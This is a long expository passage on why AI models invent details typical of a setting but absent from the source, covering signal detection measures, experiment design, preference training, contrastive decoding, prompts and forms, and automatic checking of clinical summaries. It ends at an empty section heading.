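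Marking conclusions has its own drawbacks. A note with "probably" in every line would be tiresome, and doctors might soon ignore the word. Most of this repetition can be avoided, because paraphrases and conclusions that are certain need no mark. A mark also doesn't make an empty guess useful. A model could honestly add "There is probably a sink" to every caption of a kitchen without looking at the picture. Marks can also disappear later, as they did in Kwon's experiments when a model shortened its notes.

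For most purposes, a detail counts as observed if a second person could point to it in the source. This test is useful even though every observation is arguably a conclusion, since a model infers a dog from patches of colour and a doctor infers tenderness from a wince. Anyone can point to the dog in a photograph, or to the moment in a recording when the doctor says "tender". If a man sits behind a desk that hides his chair, nobody can point to the chair, although his posture makes one very likely. "A man sitting at a desk" describes what is visible, and few readers would object to "on a chair". But if the model writes "on a swivel chair", it has probably added what people usually sit on in offices.

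## How can an experiment isolate the effect of typicality?

An experiment can isolate the effect of typicality by independently varying whether a detail is typical of the setting and whether the source contains it. For photographs of kitchens, this gives four kinds of question.

| | In the photograph | Not in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of kitchens | Visible sink | Missing sink |
| Atypical of kitchens | Visible surfboard | Missing surfboard |

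To isolate the effect of typicality, an experiment must ask about both typical and atypical things that are absent. Suppose a model reports a sink in 40% of the kitchens that have none. It might do so because kitchens usually have sinks, or because it answers "yes" to 40% of all questions about absent things. Asking about missing surfboards as well helps distinguish these explanations. In the word-list tests, for example, only the unrelated words showed that Qwen2 7B accepted new words of every kind.

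Suppose the model reports absent sinks more often than absent surfboards. It may need less evidence to report a sink, or it may be worse at telling whether a sink is there. Distinguishing these explanations requires also asking about sinks and surfboards that are visible. Cao and colleagues could not ask the equivalent questions in their main word-list test, because the critical lure is always missing from its list. They could compare how often GPT-4.1 falsely accepted lures and other new words, but could not measure how well it recognises a lure it has read.

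Sinks and surfboards also differ in size, shape and how often people write about them, so it is better to use each item in two settings, such as a kitchen and a surf shop, so that what is typical in one is atypical in the other. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used a similar design to study when models judge an action to be worthwhile. They paired a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier each with both a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. Each tool helps in one room and does harm in the other, so a model has to consider the state of the room as well as what the tool does.

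### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory turns the four rates into two measures for each kind of item. It assumes that every question gives the model some amount of evidence that the item is present, and that the model answers "yes" when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from case to case, following one bell curve for present items and another of the same width for absent ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means the model says "yes" on less evidence than a neutral observer would need.

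The formulas need only the hit rate H, which is the share of present items that the model reports, and the false-report rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| | Typical items | Atypical items |
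|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 95% | 67% |
| False-report rate F | 40% | 7% |
| z(H) | 1.64 | 0.44 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −1.48 |
| d′ | 1.64 + 0.25 ≈ 1.9 | 0.44 + 1.48 ≈ 1.9 |
| c | −½ (1.64 − 0.25) ≈ −0.7 | −½ (0.44 − 1.48) ≈ +0.5 |

This model distinguishes present from absent items equally well for both kinds, but it needs much less evidence to report a typical one. If its hit rate for typical items were 67% instead of 95%, with the same 40% of false reports, d′ would fall to 0.7 and c would be close to zero. Poor recognition of typical items would then be enough to explain the false reports, without a preference for reporting such items. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) draws the same distinction for hallucination in general.

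Most of this doesn't show up in accuracy scores. With equal numbers of present and absent items, the hypothetical model is right 77.5% of the time about typical items and 80% about atypical ones. Dong and colleagues give a real example from a test of whether models use a software tool only when they should. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy (65% and 64%, averaged over cases that called for the tool and cases that didn't). But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

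A general readiness to say "yes" lowers c for both kinds of item, so the gap between the two criteria, here about 1.2, is a better measure of the effect of typicality. An overall measure of bias can miss this effect completely. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) compares the share of "yes" answers with the share of questions for which "yes" is correct. The invented model says "yes" to 67.5% of the questions about typical items and 37% of those about atypical ones. That is 52% of all questions, and "yes" is correct for half of them, so this measure would show almost no bias.

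The criterion also has a connection with Bayes' rule. A model that wants to be right as often as possible should set it at

c = −ln(odds beforehand) / d′

where the odds are those of the item being present, before the model takes account of the picture. Working backwards, the invented model behaves as if typical items were present 79% of the time and atypical ones 27%, although each is present in half of the test pictures. The model may have carried a reasonable guess about ordinary kitchens over to a test in which sinks are unusually scarce.

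Telling the model how often items are present can change its criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text. When the prompt said that 80% of the texts were by AI instead of 20%, the criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share the prompt stated. On average, the criterion (c) changed by 1.19 and sensitivity (d′) by only 0.14. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a fair comparison requires the same prompt for typical and atypical items.

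If a model never reports an absent item, F is zero and z(F) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to every count of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions it came from. With no false reports in 50 questions, F becomes 0.5/51, or about 1%. A model may also prefer the word "yes" or "no". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, so that "no" meant the action was worthwhile. For 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for "no" explained most of the apparent reluctance to act, while the other 12 remained reluctant.

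Ignoring such biases can produce a false result. In 1982 Biederman and colleagues reported that people detect objects better in scenes where they belong. *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (1998) repeated the experiment and found the same advantage, but the advantage disappeared when the method controlled for response bias and when people had to choose between two objects. Such a choice removes the bias if both objects are equally typical, because expectation favours neither. But for invented details, the bias is part of what researchers want to measure, so a forced choice can only supplement the yes-or-no questions.

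In real data, typicality may change sensitivity as well as the criterion. One can rearrange the ORIC results into the crossed design by treating randomly chosen present objects as typical, since most things in a photograph suit it, and randomly chosen absent objects as atypical. For GPT-4o, the figures that Li, Ling and colleagues report then give a c of −0.25 and a d′ of 1.65 for typical objects, and a c of +0.12 and a d′ of 1.89 for atypical ones. The other three language models in that comparison also have a lower criterion and lower sensitivity for typical objects. One would expect the lower sensitivity if some of the absent objects that suited the scene also looked like something in the picture.

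A lower criterion does not show where in the model the bias arises. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, show this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on the direction of the tails at its ends. They simulated observers whose threshold for calling a line "long" stayed fixed at 6 cm while the tails changed the length they perceived. The illusion changed c but not d′, just as a change of threshold would have. Similarly, a kitchen scene might make the model's internal representation more sink-like, or it might lower the amount of evidence the model needs before it writes "sink". Both would produce the same false report, but a developer who wants to prevent it may need to know which one is the cause.

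### Two error rates

If 95 of 100 kitchens have a sink, a model that always reports one is wrong in only 5% of its reports, but its false-report rate is 100% because it reports a sink in all five kitchens without one. The share of wrong reports helps a reader decide whether to believe a caption that mentions a sink, while the false-report rate shows whether the model can detect that a sink is missing. An experiment on typicality needs the false-report rate, because the share of wrong reports depends on how common the item is.

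One of the two rates can even be higher for the typical item while the other is higher for the atypical item. The example below applies the invented hit and false-report rates above to 100 kitchens, with a typical item that 95 of them contain and an atypical one that 5 contain.

| | Typical item | Atypical item |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 90.3 | 3.4 |
| False reports | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Share of reports that are wrong | 2% | 67% |
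| False-report rate | 40% | 7% |

The model is much more likely to invent a missing item if the item is typical, but its reports of atypical items are still far less reliable because those items are present less often. This difference in how often items are present also largely explains the low error rate that Steyvers and Hemmer found for expected objects in unaltered scenes.

### How to be sure that a detail was absent

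Unaltered sources are impractical for measuring false-report rates. If 5 in 100 kitchens lack a sink, researchers need about 1,000 photographs to find 50 such kitchens, and these may be unusual in other ways, such as being unfinished. Researchers therefore often remove the detail themselves or choose sources in which it is impossible.

Removing the detail allows a direct comparison of the same source with and without it, but the removal may leave traces. A black patch on a railway line in an image suggests that something was there. If someone deletes the test run from an agent's log, the times may jump by ten minutes, or a later line may read "tests green, merging". "The agent ran the tests" would then be a valid inference. One control is to remove something irrelevant of the same length from other copies and see whether the editing alone changes the answers.

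Replacing the detail with something unusual avoids an obvious hole, but it both removes the typical item and adds a surprising one. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter. They removed an object from each photograph, such as a laptop from an office, and had an image generator insert other objects that suited the scene to different degrees. As a control, they also had it draw a new object of the original kind, such as another laptop. Models asked to name the object in that part of the picture were right about 80% of the time for the original and redrawn objects, 50% for different objects that suited the scene well, and 40% for those that suited it less.

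So most of the drop occurred even when the new object suited the scene. Someone who compared only a laptop with a piece of ham would have attributed the whole drop to typicality. The models also did slightly better on the redrawn objects than on the originals, possibly because the editing left faint traces that made the objects stand out. Merlo and colleagues therefore repeated some tests on unedited photographs of rooms with fitting and unfitting objects, and the effect of the scene remained. The models had to name a visible object, so these tests do not measure false reports, but the same controls would work equally well in a study that does.

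Xu and colleagues had a related difficulty when they replaced objects with ones that rarely appear beside the rest of the scene. In free descriptions, all seven models they tested mentioned absent objects more often for the edited pictures than for the whole collection. MiniCPM-o 2.6 made such errors in 30.0% of its descriptions of the edited pictures, compared with 22.9% for the whole collection. Removing an object that usually appears with the others would be expected to reduce these errors, so the edits probably affected the models in some other way too.

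An experimenter can avoid editing sources by choosing ones that could not contain the detail. Nobody can physically examine a patient over the telephone, and a sound recording cannot show whether a suspect avoided eye contact. But no matching source then contains the detail, so the experiment cannot measure a hit rate. Telephone calls also differ from visits in what people discuss and how long they talk. If the model falsely reports an examination, the cause might be that examinations are typical of consultations, or that the model did not identify the conversation as a telephone call.

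Finally, researchers can withhold the source, as Asadi and colleagues did with their questions about missing pictures. This shows what a model expects, but not whether it would ignore contrary evidence. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) studied false reports of colours, materials and states such as "open", and found that the answers three models favoured when given a blank image barely predicted their errors with the real one. A blank image also removes context, such as the kitchen that makes a sink likely, so typicality could still have contributed to those errors. But answers without a source are a poor substitute for a test with one.

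### An experiment with logs

Logs avoid many of these problems because a program can generate them from a list of events. Researchers then know exactly what each log contains, and they can omit a step before generating the log instead of deleting it from a finished one. No published study in this area appears to have done this for typical details, but the experiment would be fairly simple.

The experiment uses pairs of record types, such as logs of a programming task and logs of the repair of a failed server. Running the test suite is typical of the programming task and unusual in the repair, and the reverse is true of restarting a service. Both steps must be possible in both types of record. The program writes each log in four versions: with both steps, with only the test run, with only the restart, and with neither. Ten such pairs, with eight different logs for each type, give 160 logs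 and 640 versions. Asking about both steps in every version yields 320 answers for each of the four cells of the design.

The tasks should be new, so that the logs are not in any model's training data. Each log should state that it records every command, because otherwise a missing test run might have happened without being logged. Nothing else in the log should depend on the missing step or closely resemble it. A line such as "style check passed", for example, could be confused with a test result.

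To decide what is typical, researchers should ask other people rather than rely only on their own intuition. When Steyvers and Hemmer asked people what they would expect in each kind of place, all 22 listed a television for a hotel room, and 20 of 22 listed a computer for an office. For logs, about 20 engineers could list the steps they expect in each kind of record. A step might count as typical if at least 80% list it and as atypical if at most 5% do, with the limits fixed in advance. Researchers should also count how often each step appears in real logs and have the model list the likely steps before it sees a log, because what people expect, what happens and what a model has learned from text can all differ.

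In one conversation, the model lists everything that the agent did. In separate conversations, it answers "Does the log record a test run?" and the reversed question "Is a test run missing from the log?" The list matters more because models mostly invent details when nobody has asked about them. An ordinary summary would be less suitable because leaving out a step is often reasonable rather than an error.

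In a further condition, the experimenter could tell the model that half of the logs lack the step. If the false reports then mostly disappear while the hit rate stays high, the model was able to read the log but had relied on what usually happens. Another control would be to add or remove a neutral step, such as opening a file, to check that length alone does not change the answers. Repeating the experiment with much longer logs would also help, because a single missing step is harder to notice in them.

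People who have not seen the logs read the model's lists and record whether each one states that the step took place, presents it as a guess, says that it is missing, or does not mention it. A program then compares these records with the events in the logs. The scorers don't judge whether a statement is true, so they can't accept a false claim that the agent ran tests just because agents usually do. "The agent probably ran the tests" is counted separately because it is marked as a conclusion. Statements that follow from other events in the log are also counted separately, and the researchers should identify these before they see any output.

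If typicality causes inventions, models should report a test run that the log omits more often in programming logs than in repair logs, and a restart that the log omits more often in repair logs. The criterion for reporting a step should also be lower where the step is typical. Equal false-report rates would count against the hypothesis if the experiment were precise enough to detect a difference that matters. With rates near 5%, 320 answers per cell would give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points on the difference. The true margin would be somewhat wider because versions of the same log are not independent.

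A high false-report rate for the test run in both kinds of log would also count against an effect of typicality, because it would suggest that the model tends to mention tests regardless of the setting. If false reports rose for typical steps while hits fell, and the criterion did not change, the model would be reading those steps less accurately rather than favouring them.

Current models may make no errors on short logs. If none of 320 answers contained a false report, the true rate of false reports would probably be below about 1%. That would be good news for anyone using models on such logs, but it would leave the hypothesis untested. With no errors in either condition, we couldn't tell whether typicality makes a difference when models do make mistakes.

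## What makes models keep to what they were shown?

In tests with pictures, training models to prefer accurate descriptions over ones with invented objects has reduced false reports the most. A popular alternative, which adjusts the model's word scores while it writes, does little when researchers compare it with a fair baseline. There is less evidence for text. Telling models not to make things up helps some but not others, and models seem to invent details when a form requires an answer, which they would avoid if they could leave the field blank. Any of these measures can also make a model leave out things that are in the source, and many studies do not check for this.

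### Training on pairs of descriptions

A model can learn from pairs of texts about the same picture, one better than the other. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a picture v, a prompt x, a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, training reduces the quantity

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x, v) / π₀(y⁺ | x, v)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x, v) / π₀(y⁻ | x, v)] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives a text, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, often 0.1, sets how much each change counts. At the start of training, both ratios of π to π₀ are 1 and L is about 0.69. If the preferred text becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, L falls to 0.63.

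L depends only on how probable the two texts are relative to each other, so it also falls when both become less probable, as long as the rejected text's probability falls further. This training can therefore make correct descriptions less likely too.

HII-DPO, which Yang and colleagues developed alongside their benchmark, applies DPO to photographs with a masked object. They took 8,000 photographs from a different collection than the test pictures and kept the masked versions that misled the model they wanted to train. That model then described them sentence by sentence, and an object detector checked whether the things it named were visible. Paired texts share an opening and differ in one sentence. For example, both might begin "A woman stands in a kitchen." The preferred text continues "She is in front of a stove", and the rejected one "There is a sink to her left", although the sink is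 masked.

The shared opening matters because a description with one invented object is otherwise mostly true, and rejecting all of it would discourage the true sentences as well. When Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of whole descriptions, 12.5% of its descriptions of ordinary photographs still mentioned an absent object. With single-sentence pairs, 4.0% did. (The second method also yields more pairs per picture, which may explain part of the difference.)

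The table below gives false-report rates before and after training. The first two numeric columns cover the masked pictures, and the last shows how often descriptions of ordinary photographs mention an absent object.

| Model | "Yes" to a direct question | Named in a description | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% → 28.1% | 68.6% → 18.8% | 52.7% → 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5% → 43.8% | 67.9% → 17.5% | 46.0% → 2.9% |
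| Qwen2-VL-2B | 4.1% → 4.7% | 59.0% → 15.5% | 15.3% → 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6% → 2.2% | 47.0% → 17.4% | 15.0% → 2.8% |

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on misleading pictures in particular helps by also training LLaVA-1.5-7B on pictures with randomly chosen objects masked. This reduced false reports in its descriptions from 68.6% to 37.2%, while HII-DPO, which masks objects that the model tends to invent, reduced them to 18.8%. More than half of the improvement therefore did not depend on choosing those objects. The test pictures were also chosen for being misleading, which somewhat favours HII-DPO, but it did better on ordinary photographs as well (4.0% against 9.3%).

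*TrueBrief* (2026) applies similar training to text. It makes rejected summaries by replacing names and other facts in a correct summary with false ones, or by adding unsupported information. If the result for pictures carries over to text, which would be easy to test, rejected examples with random falsehoods would do less to prevent invented typical details than rejected notes containing "chest clear" when nobody listened to the chest.

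### What the training costs

HII-DPO had little effect on the models' general abilities. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 78.5% to 77.8% on VQAv2, a test of ordinary questions about pictures, and improved on two of the three other general tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.2 points on one test.

In another variant, Yang and colleagues used the masked pictures as negative examples, adding them to an existing set of training pairs. The text stays the same while the picture changes, and the model learns to give a description a higher probability with the original photograph than with the masked one. False reports on the masked pictures fell to 8.6% in descriptions and 13.5% under direct questions, from 38.8% and 38.3% with the existing set alone. General performance declined more clearly in this variant, with scores on the four general tests falling by between 0.4 and 1.4 points.

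Yang and colleagues attribute this drawback to the training's effect on the parts of a description that remain true. When a mask hides the sink, "a stove, a fridge and a sink" is still two-thirds right, but the training makes the whole phrase less likely. They say the model becomes briefer and less likely to give details, but their benchmark results do not show how many visible objects it still names.

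One of their examples shows why that figure would be useful. Given a picture with the dining table masked, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B describes children gathered around a dining table while a man prepares to cut a cake. After HII-DPO, the model describes the man, the girls and the cake, but no table. It also no longer mentions a knife, a cup or a handbag. If those three objects were visible, the training removed three correct details along with the invented one.

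Khayatan and colleagues measured both kinds of error. The training that taught LLaVA-1.5-7B to reject most false premises also uses DPO. One version gives more weight to pairs with a clear contrast, such as one answer that denies an object is present and another that assumes it is. With this version, the model's false reports of absent objects that suited the scene fell from 41.5% to 18.7%, but its hit rate for present objects also fell, from 94.9% to 84.3%. In signal detection terms, the model became more cautious about saying "yes" (the criterion, c, rose from −0.71 to −0.06) but hardly better at telling present objects from absent ones (sensitivity, d′, rose from 1.85 to 1.90).

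More caution was an improvement here, because the model had been far too ready to say "yes". But on a separate test of questions that take an object for granted, the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B often rejected premises that were true. After training, its accuracy rose from 0.5% to 73.5% when the object was absent, but fell from 100% to 72.4% when it was present.

The model's descriptions improved more clearly. After the unweighted version of the training, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 13.9% to 3.1%. The F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the named objects with the share of present objects named, rose from 66.8 to 73.9. Together, these figures imply that the descriptions named about 60% of the objects in the pictures, up from about 55%, so reducing inventions need not make descriptions less complete.

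The choice of preference pairs probably affects how well a model keeps to what it was shown. Khayatan and colleagues noticed that if the preferred descriptions are systematically shorter or longer than the others, a model can learn the length instead of the accuracy. They had made each pair by giving the model a hint about which objects were present for only one of the two texts. To keep the lengths similar, they also made pairs in which both texts came from prompts with hints, one hint correct and the other incorrect.

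### Subtracting what the model expects

Contrastive decoding changes how the model picks words and needs no training. At each step the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the picture and once with a degraded picture or none at all. The second set of scores should mostly reflect the language prior, so the method subtracts it:

new score(w) = (1 + α) · score(w | v) − α · score(w | v*)

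Here v is the picture, v* is a degraded copy of it or no picture at all, and α, often 1, sets the strength. Both scores also depend on the prompt and the text so far. The numbers below are made up to show the calculation for the next word after "a kitchen with a stove and a", when the picture has a fridge and a clock but no sink.

| Next word | Score with picture | Score without | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
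|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 41% | 52% |
| sink | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 50% | 29% |
| clock | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 9% | 19% |

"Sink" drops from first place because the picture adds little to its score. But a real sink that is small or half hidden could produce the same two scores, 3.2 and 3.0, and the subtraction would then lower the rank of a correct word. The method has this weakness for typical details in general, because seeing an object changes its score only slightly when the model already strongly expects it.

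A real sink may still be recognisable in a degraded picture, so the subtraction can remove visual evidence along with the expectation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Language Priors in Large Vision-Language Models by Cross-Images Contrastive Decoding*, therefore use a completely different photograph as v*. Even if that photograph shows a beach, the model will still expect a sink when the text so far mentions a kitchen. They also skip the subtraction wherever the two pictures lead to almost the same predictions, since the words predicted there are mostly ones the sentence needs for fluency.

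Several groups have reported that contrastive decoding reduces hallucination, but two studies attribute much of the gain to a cutoff used in most versions, which discards any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. In an example from *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025), a model asked about an absent cell phone gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. If it picks its answer at random using these probabilities, it is wrong 8.8% of the time. The cutoff discards "yes", because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers correctly. Always choosing the most probable word (greedy decoding) has the same effect and needs no second picture.

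In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on descriptions of 500 photographs. They measured the share of descriptions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Contrast with a noisy picture | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
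| Contrast with the least relevant parts of the picture | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Discarding unlikely words, no contrast | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size. This lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4% for the noisy-picture method and hardly changed it for the other. So the contrast was not selectively removing absent objects.

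Yin and colleagues found another misleading gain in yes-or-no questions. Contrastive decoding with the noisy picture made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "yes" more often. This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% in a part of POPE with random foils, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely. In another part, the foils suited the scene and the model already answered "yes" too often, so accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The second result is the relevant one for invented typical details. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains similar to those of contrastive decoding.

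Neither study tested Zhao and colleagues' different-photograph method or Ren and colleagues' text-only version, which subtracts more strongly when the predictions with and without the picture are similar. Those versions may work better. But Zhao and colleagues drew words at random and also discarded unlikely ones, so their results should be compared with greedy decoding.

In another approach that needs no training, Liu, Wen and colleagues have the model write several captions, check the objects it names, and then select or combine captions. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut by 65.6% the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image.

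### Does it help to say "don't make it up"?

The simplest measure for text is to instruct the model to state only what the source contains. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) ran a large controlled test of this in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted made-up facts into Balzac's novels so that models could not answer from general knowledge, and asked about facts in the text, conclusions that follow from them, and things the text does not mention. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer the model could infer without new assumptions. The stricter prompt added "Don't make it up" and told the model to answer "Not mentioned" where appropriate.

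| Model | No invention when the text has no answer | Stated facts found | Correct inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 74.1% → 89.8% | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.7% → 91.2% | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% → 87.0% | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% |

The instruction made a large difference to only one model, ChatGPT-5-mini, and it also made that model miss more facts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the text lacks the answer. If an invention and a missed fact are equally bad, and every question either is about a stated fact or has no answer, the model's 15.7-point gain on unanswerable questions outweighs its 6.1-point loss on the others only when more than about 28% of questions are unanswerable. With the longest texts the model could take,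 the gain and the loss were both 17 points, so the threshold rises to half.

The trade-off is not inevitable, since DeepSeek-V3.2 invented less and lost almost nothing. All four models are relatively cheap, and stronger ones may respond differently. The test can't show which part of the stricter prompt worked, because the prompt combined a prohibition with a ready-made way to say that something is missing. The missing facts were about fictional characters, so the results may not apply to details that a model strongly predicts, such as a normal examination.

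### Forms that allow a blank

A form can undo such an instruction. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested models on forms whose answers were not in the source. In one test, a model had to report on a customer's contact with a support service without the transcript. It was given only details such as the ticket's high priority and the customer's three previous contacts. One required field was for the customer's mood and had a fixed list of answers. The model filled it with an invented answer, such as "frustrated", in all 20 trials. Another field was for a representative quotation and accepted any text. The model never invented a quotation and instead wrote that none was available.

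The two fields also require different kinds of information, and a model may be more careful about inventing someone's words than about guessing a mood. In every trial, Claude Sonnet refused to invent a customer's words, but it invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials with a social-media thread. So the comparison does not prove that the fixed list caused the invention. But every case in *PhantomFill* with a 100% invention rate had a required field with a fixed list and no option such as "unknown".

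All models except phi-4 and Claude Opus tended to invent a value for a required field, despite explicit instructions not to invent anything. In the customer test, Opus ignored the prescribed form and returned its own, with the status "insufficient data". This is more honest than "frustrated", but software that expects the original form will still reject it. An "unknown" option would let the model give the same answer in the expected form.

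Extraction from clinical records needs separate answers for a negative finding and for a subject the record never mentions. The prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) offers three values for discharge summaries, "yes", "no" and "not documented". For substance use, "Patient denies alcohol use" counts as "no", but a summary that never mentions the subject counts as "not documented". Without the third value, a model would have to report a finding even when the summary gives none, and the typical finding is usually "no".

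The way researchers score forms also matters. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test with business documents, a model earns credit for leaving a field blank when the document has no value for it, and inventing a value counts as an error. This removes the reward for filling every field. However, if the document does contain a value, leaving the field blank is penalized as much as entering a wrong one. An unsure model therefore still scores better on average by guessing whenever its guess is more likely to be right than the field is to be blank in the document. A different benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), counts inventions and omissions separately, so users can decide which matters more.

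### Quotations, source links and known facts

Asking a model to quote the relevant passages before it summarises them should help, because a detail such as "chest clear" then needs a passage to support it. But a model generates quotations word by word, like any other text, so it can invent those too. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) prevents this by allowing the model, while it is quoting, to choose only words that continue an exact passage of the source. The model can still follow a real quotation with a claim that the quotation does not support.

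No controlled test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated the effect of quoting before summarising. The closest result comes from Asgari and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 hallucinated far more when it first broke the transcript into separate facts than it did with their best prompt. But GPT-4 wrote those facts in its own words, and exact quotations might have worked better.

A related measure is to link each claim to its source. *EviStreams* (2026) describes a system for medical reviews in which a user can expand any extracted value, such as the country "Brazil", to see the sentence and page it came from. This makes checking easier, but there seems to be no controlled test of whether requiring links makes a model invent less.

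There is some evidence that requiring a source passage for each claim can remove correct information. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes software that ties each extracted value to exact passages and then verifies it. The model often found the right information, but the verification step deleted it, mainly when the information was spread over several places in the document. Valid inferences are especially at risk because they often combine several passages. Allowing more than one passage per claim would reduce this problem but make each claim harder to check.

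Supplying known facts, such as a patient's name and the date of the visit, should remove the need to guess them. Fox and colleagues estimated the possible gain by leaving invented identities and dates out of their count, but did not test it by giving the scribes a record. They also note that it is unknown what a scribe would do if the record and the conversation disagreed. A controlled test would run the same consultations with and without the patient's details, and include some outdated details.

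*PhantomFill* offers indirect evidence that supplying the facts helps. When the customer's transcript was included, all four models in that test filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials. They could therefore do the task when they had the information, but a whole transcript contains much more than a name and a date.

### Fewer inventions, or just less text?

A model can avoid every invention by writing almost nothing. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, evaluators found four inventions in GPT-4's summaries of intensive-care records and none in those by ChatGPT or Llama 2. But the latter two models' summaries were also less comprehensive, which the researchers give as the reason. (All three models are long out of date.)

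Omissions may already be a larger problem than inventions in some products. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' records. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Physicians may notice a missing fact about their own patient more easily than a plausible addition, so the comments do not show which error was more common. If omissions are the larger problem, halving the inventions by shortening the summaries could leave physicians worse off.

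A fair comparison would therefore report how much of the source's important content each version includes and how much it invents. For typical details, it should also distinguish between leaving a detail out and stating that it wasn't recorded. If a note does not mention the chest, a reader cannot tell whether the doctor skipped the examination or the model left out a normal result. With "Chest: no examination recorded", nothing is invented, and the next doctor can see that it may be worth listening to the chest.

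## How well do automatic checks and human reviewers find invented details?

Automatic checks find many of the unsupported statements in AI-written text, but how many they flag depends heavily on their instructions. In one experiment, the same model classified 9.3% of a set of suspected errors as real under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error, and when researchers planted errors in AI drafts, physicians missed about two thirds of them. None of these experiments compared typical invented details with unlikely ones, so it remains a hypothesis that typical ones are harder to catch.

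### Checking a summary claim by claim

Most automatic checks split a text into separate claims and look for support for each. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, give an example with a short hospital summary written by Llama 3.1 70B. The patient is a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. According to the summary, he arrived with nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain, and doctors later intubated him (put a breathing tube into his windpipe) because his septic shock was getting worse. VeriFact checks the summary as follows:

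1. Llama splits it into 30 short claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." It does the same with all the notes in the patient's record, which gives a large collection of facts.
2. For each claim, a search program picks out the facts closest to it in meaning or wording.
3. Llama compares the claim with these facts and calls it supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed.

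VeriFact found support for 27 of the 30 claims. It rejected septic shock as the reason for the intubation because the nurses recorded that the man was intubated for a procedure. It also found no mention of vomiting or of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. All three look like typical details, since septic shock is a common reason for intubation, vomiting often accompanies nausea, and the man had other heart problems.

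Each step can go wrong. In another summary, a list of tests and a list of negative findings led Llama to extract the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye. The search matters even more for invented details, because showing that nothing supports a claim requires a search that misses nothing. The man may have vomited, for example, and the search may have missed the note that recorded it. The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts per claim, the most that the researchers' hardware allowed.

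The check also treats everything in the record as true. If a doctor signs a note with an invented "chest clear", a later summary can repeat it and pass the check. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) found that unsupported diagnoses in AI-generated notes, even hedged ones, carried over into later summaries, and that standard metrics missed them. In a small human evaluation, 7 of 14 such diagnoses carried over, and reviewers thought 5 of the 7 would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

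### Does the checker match clinicians?

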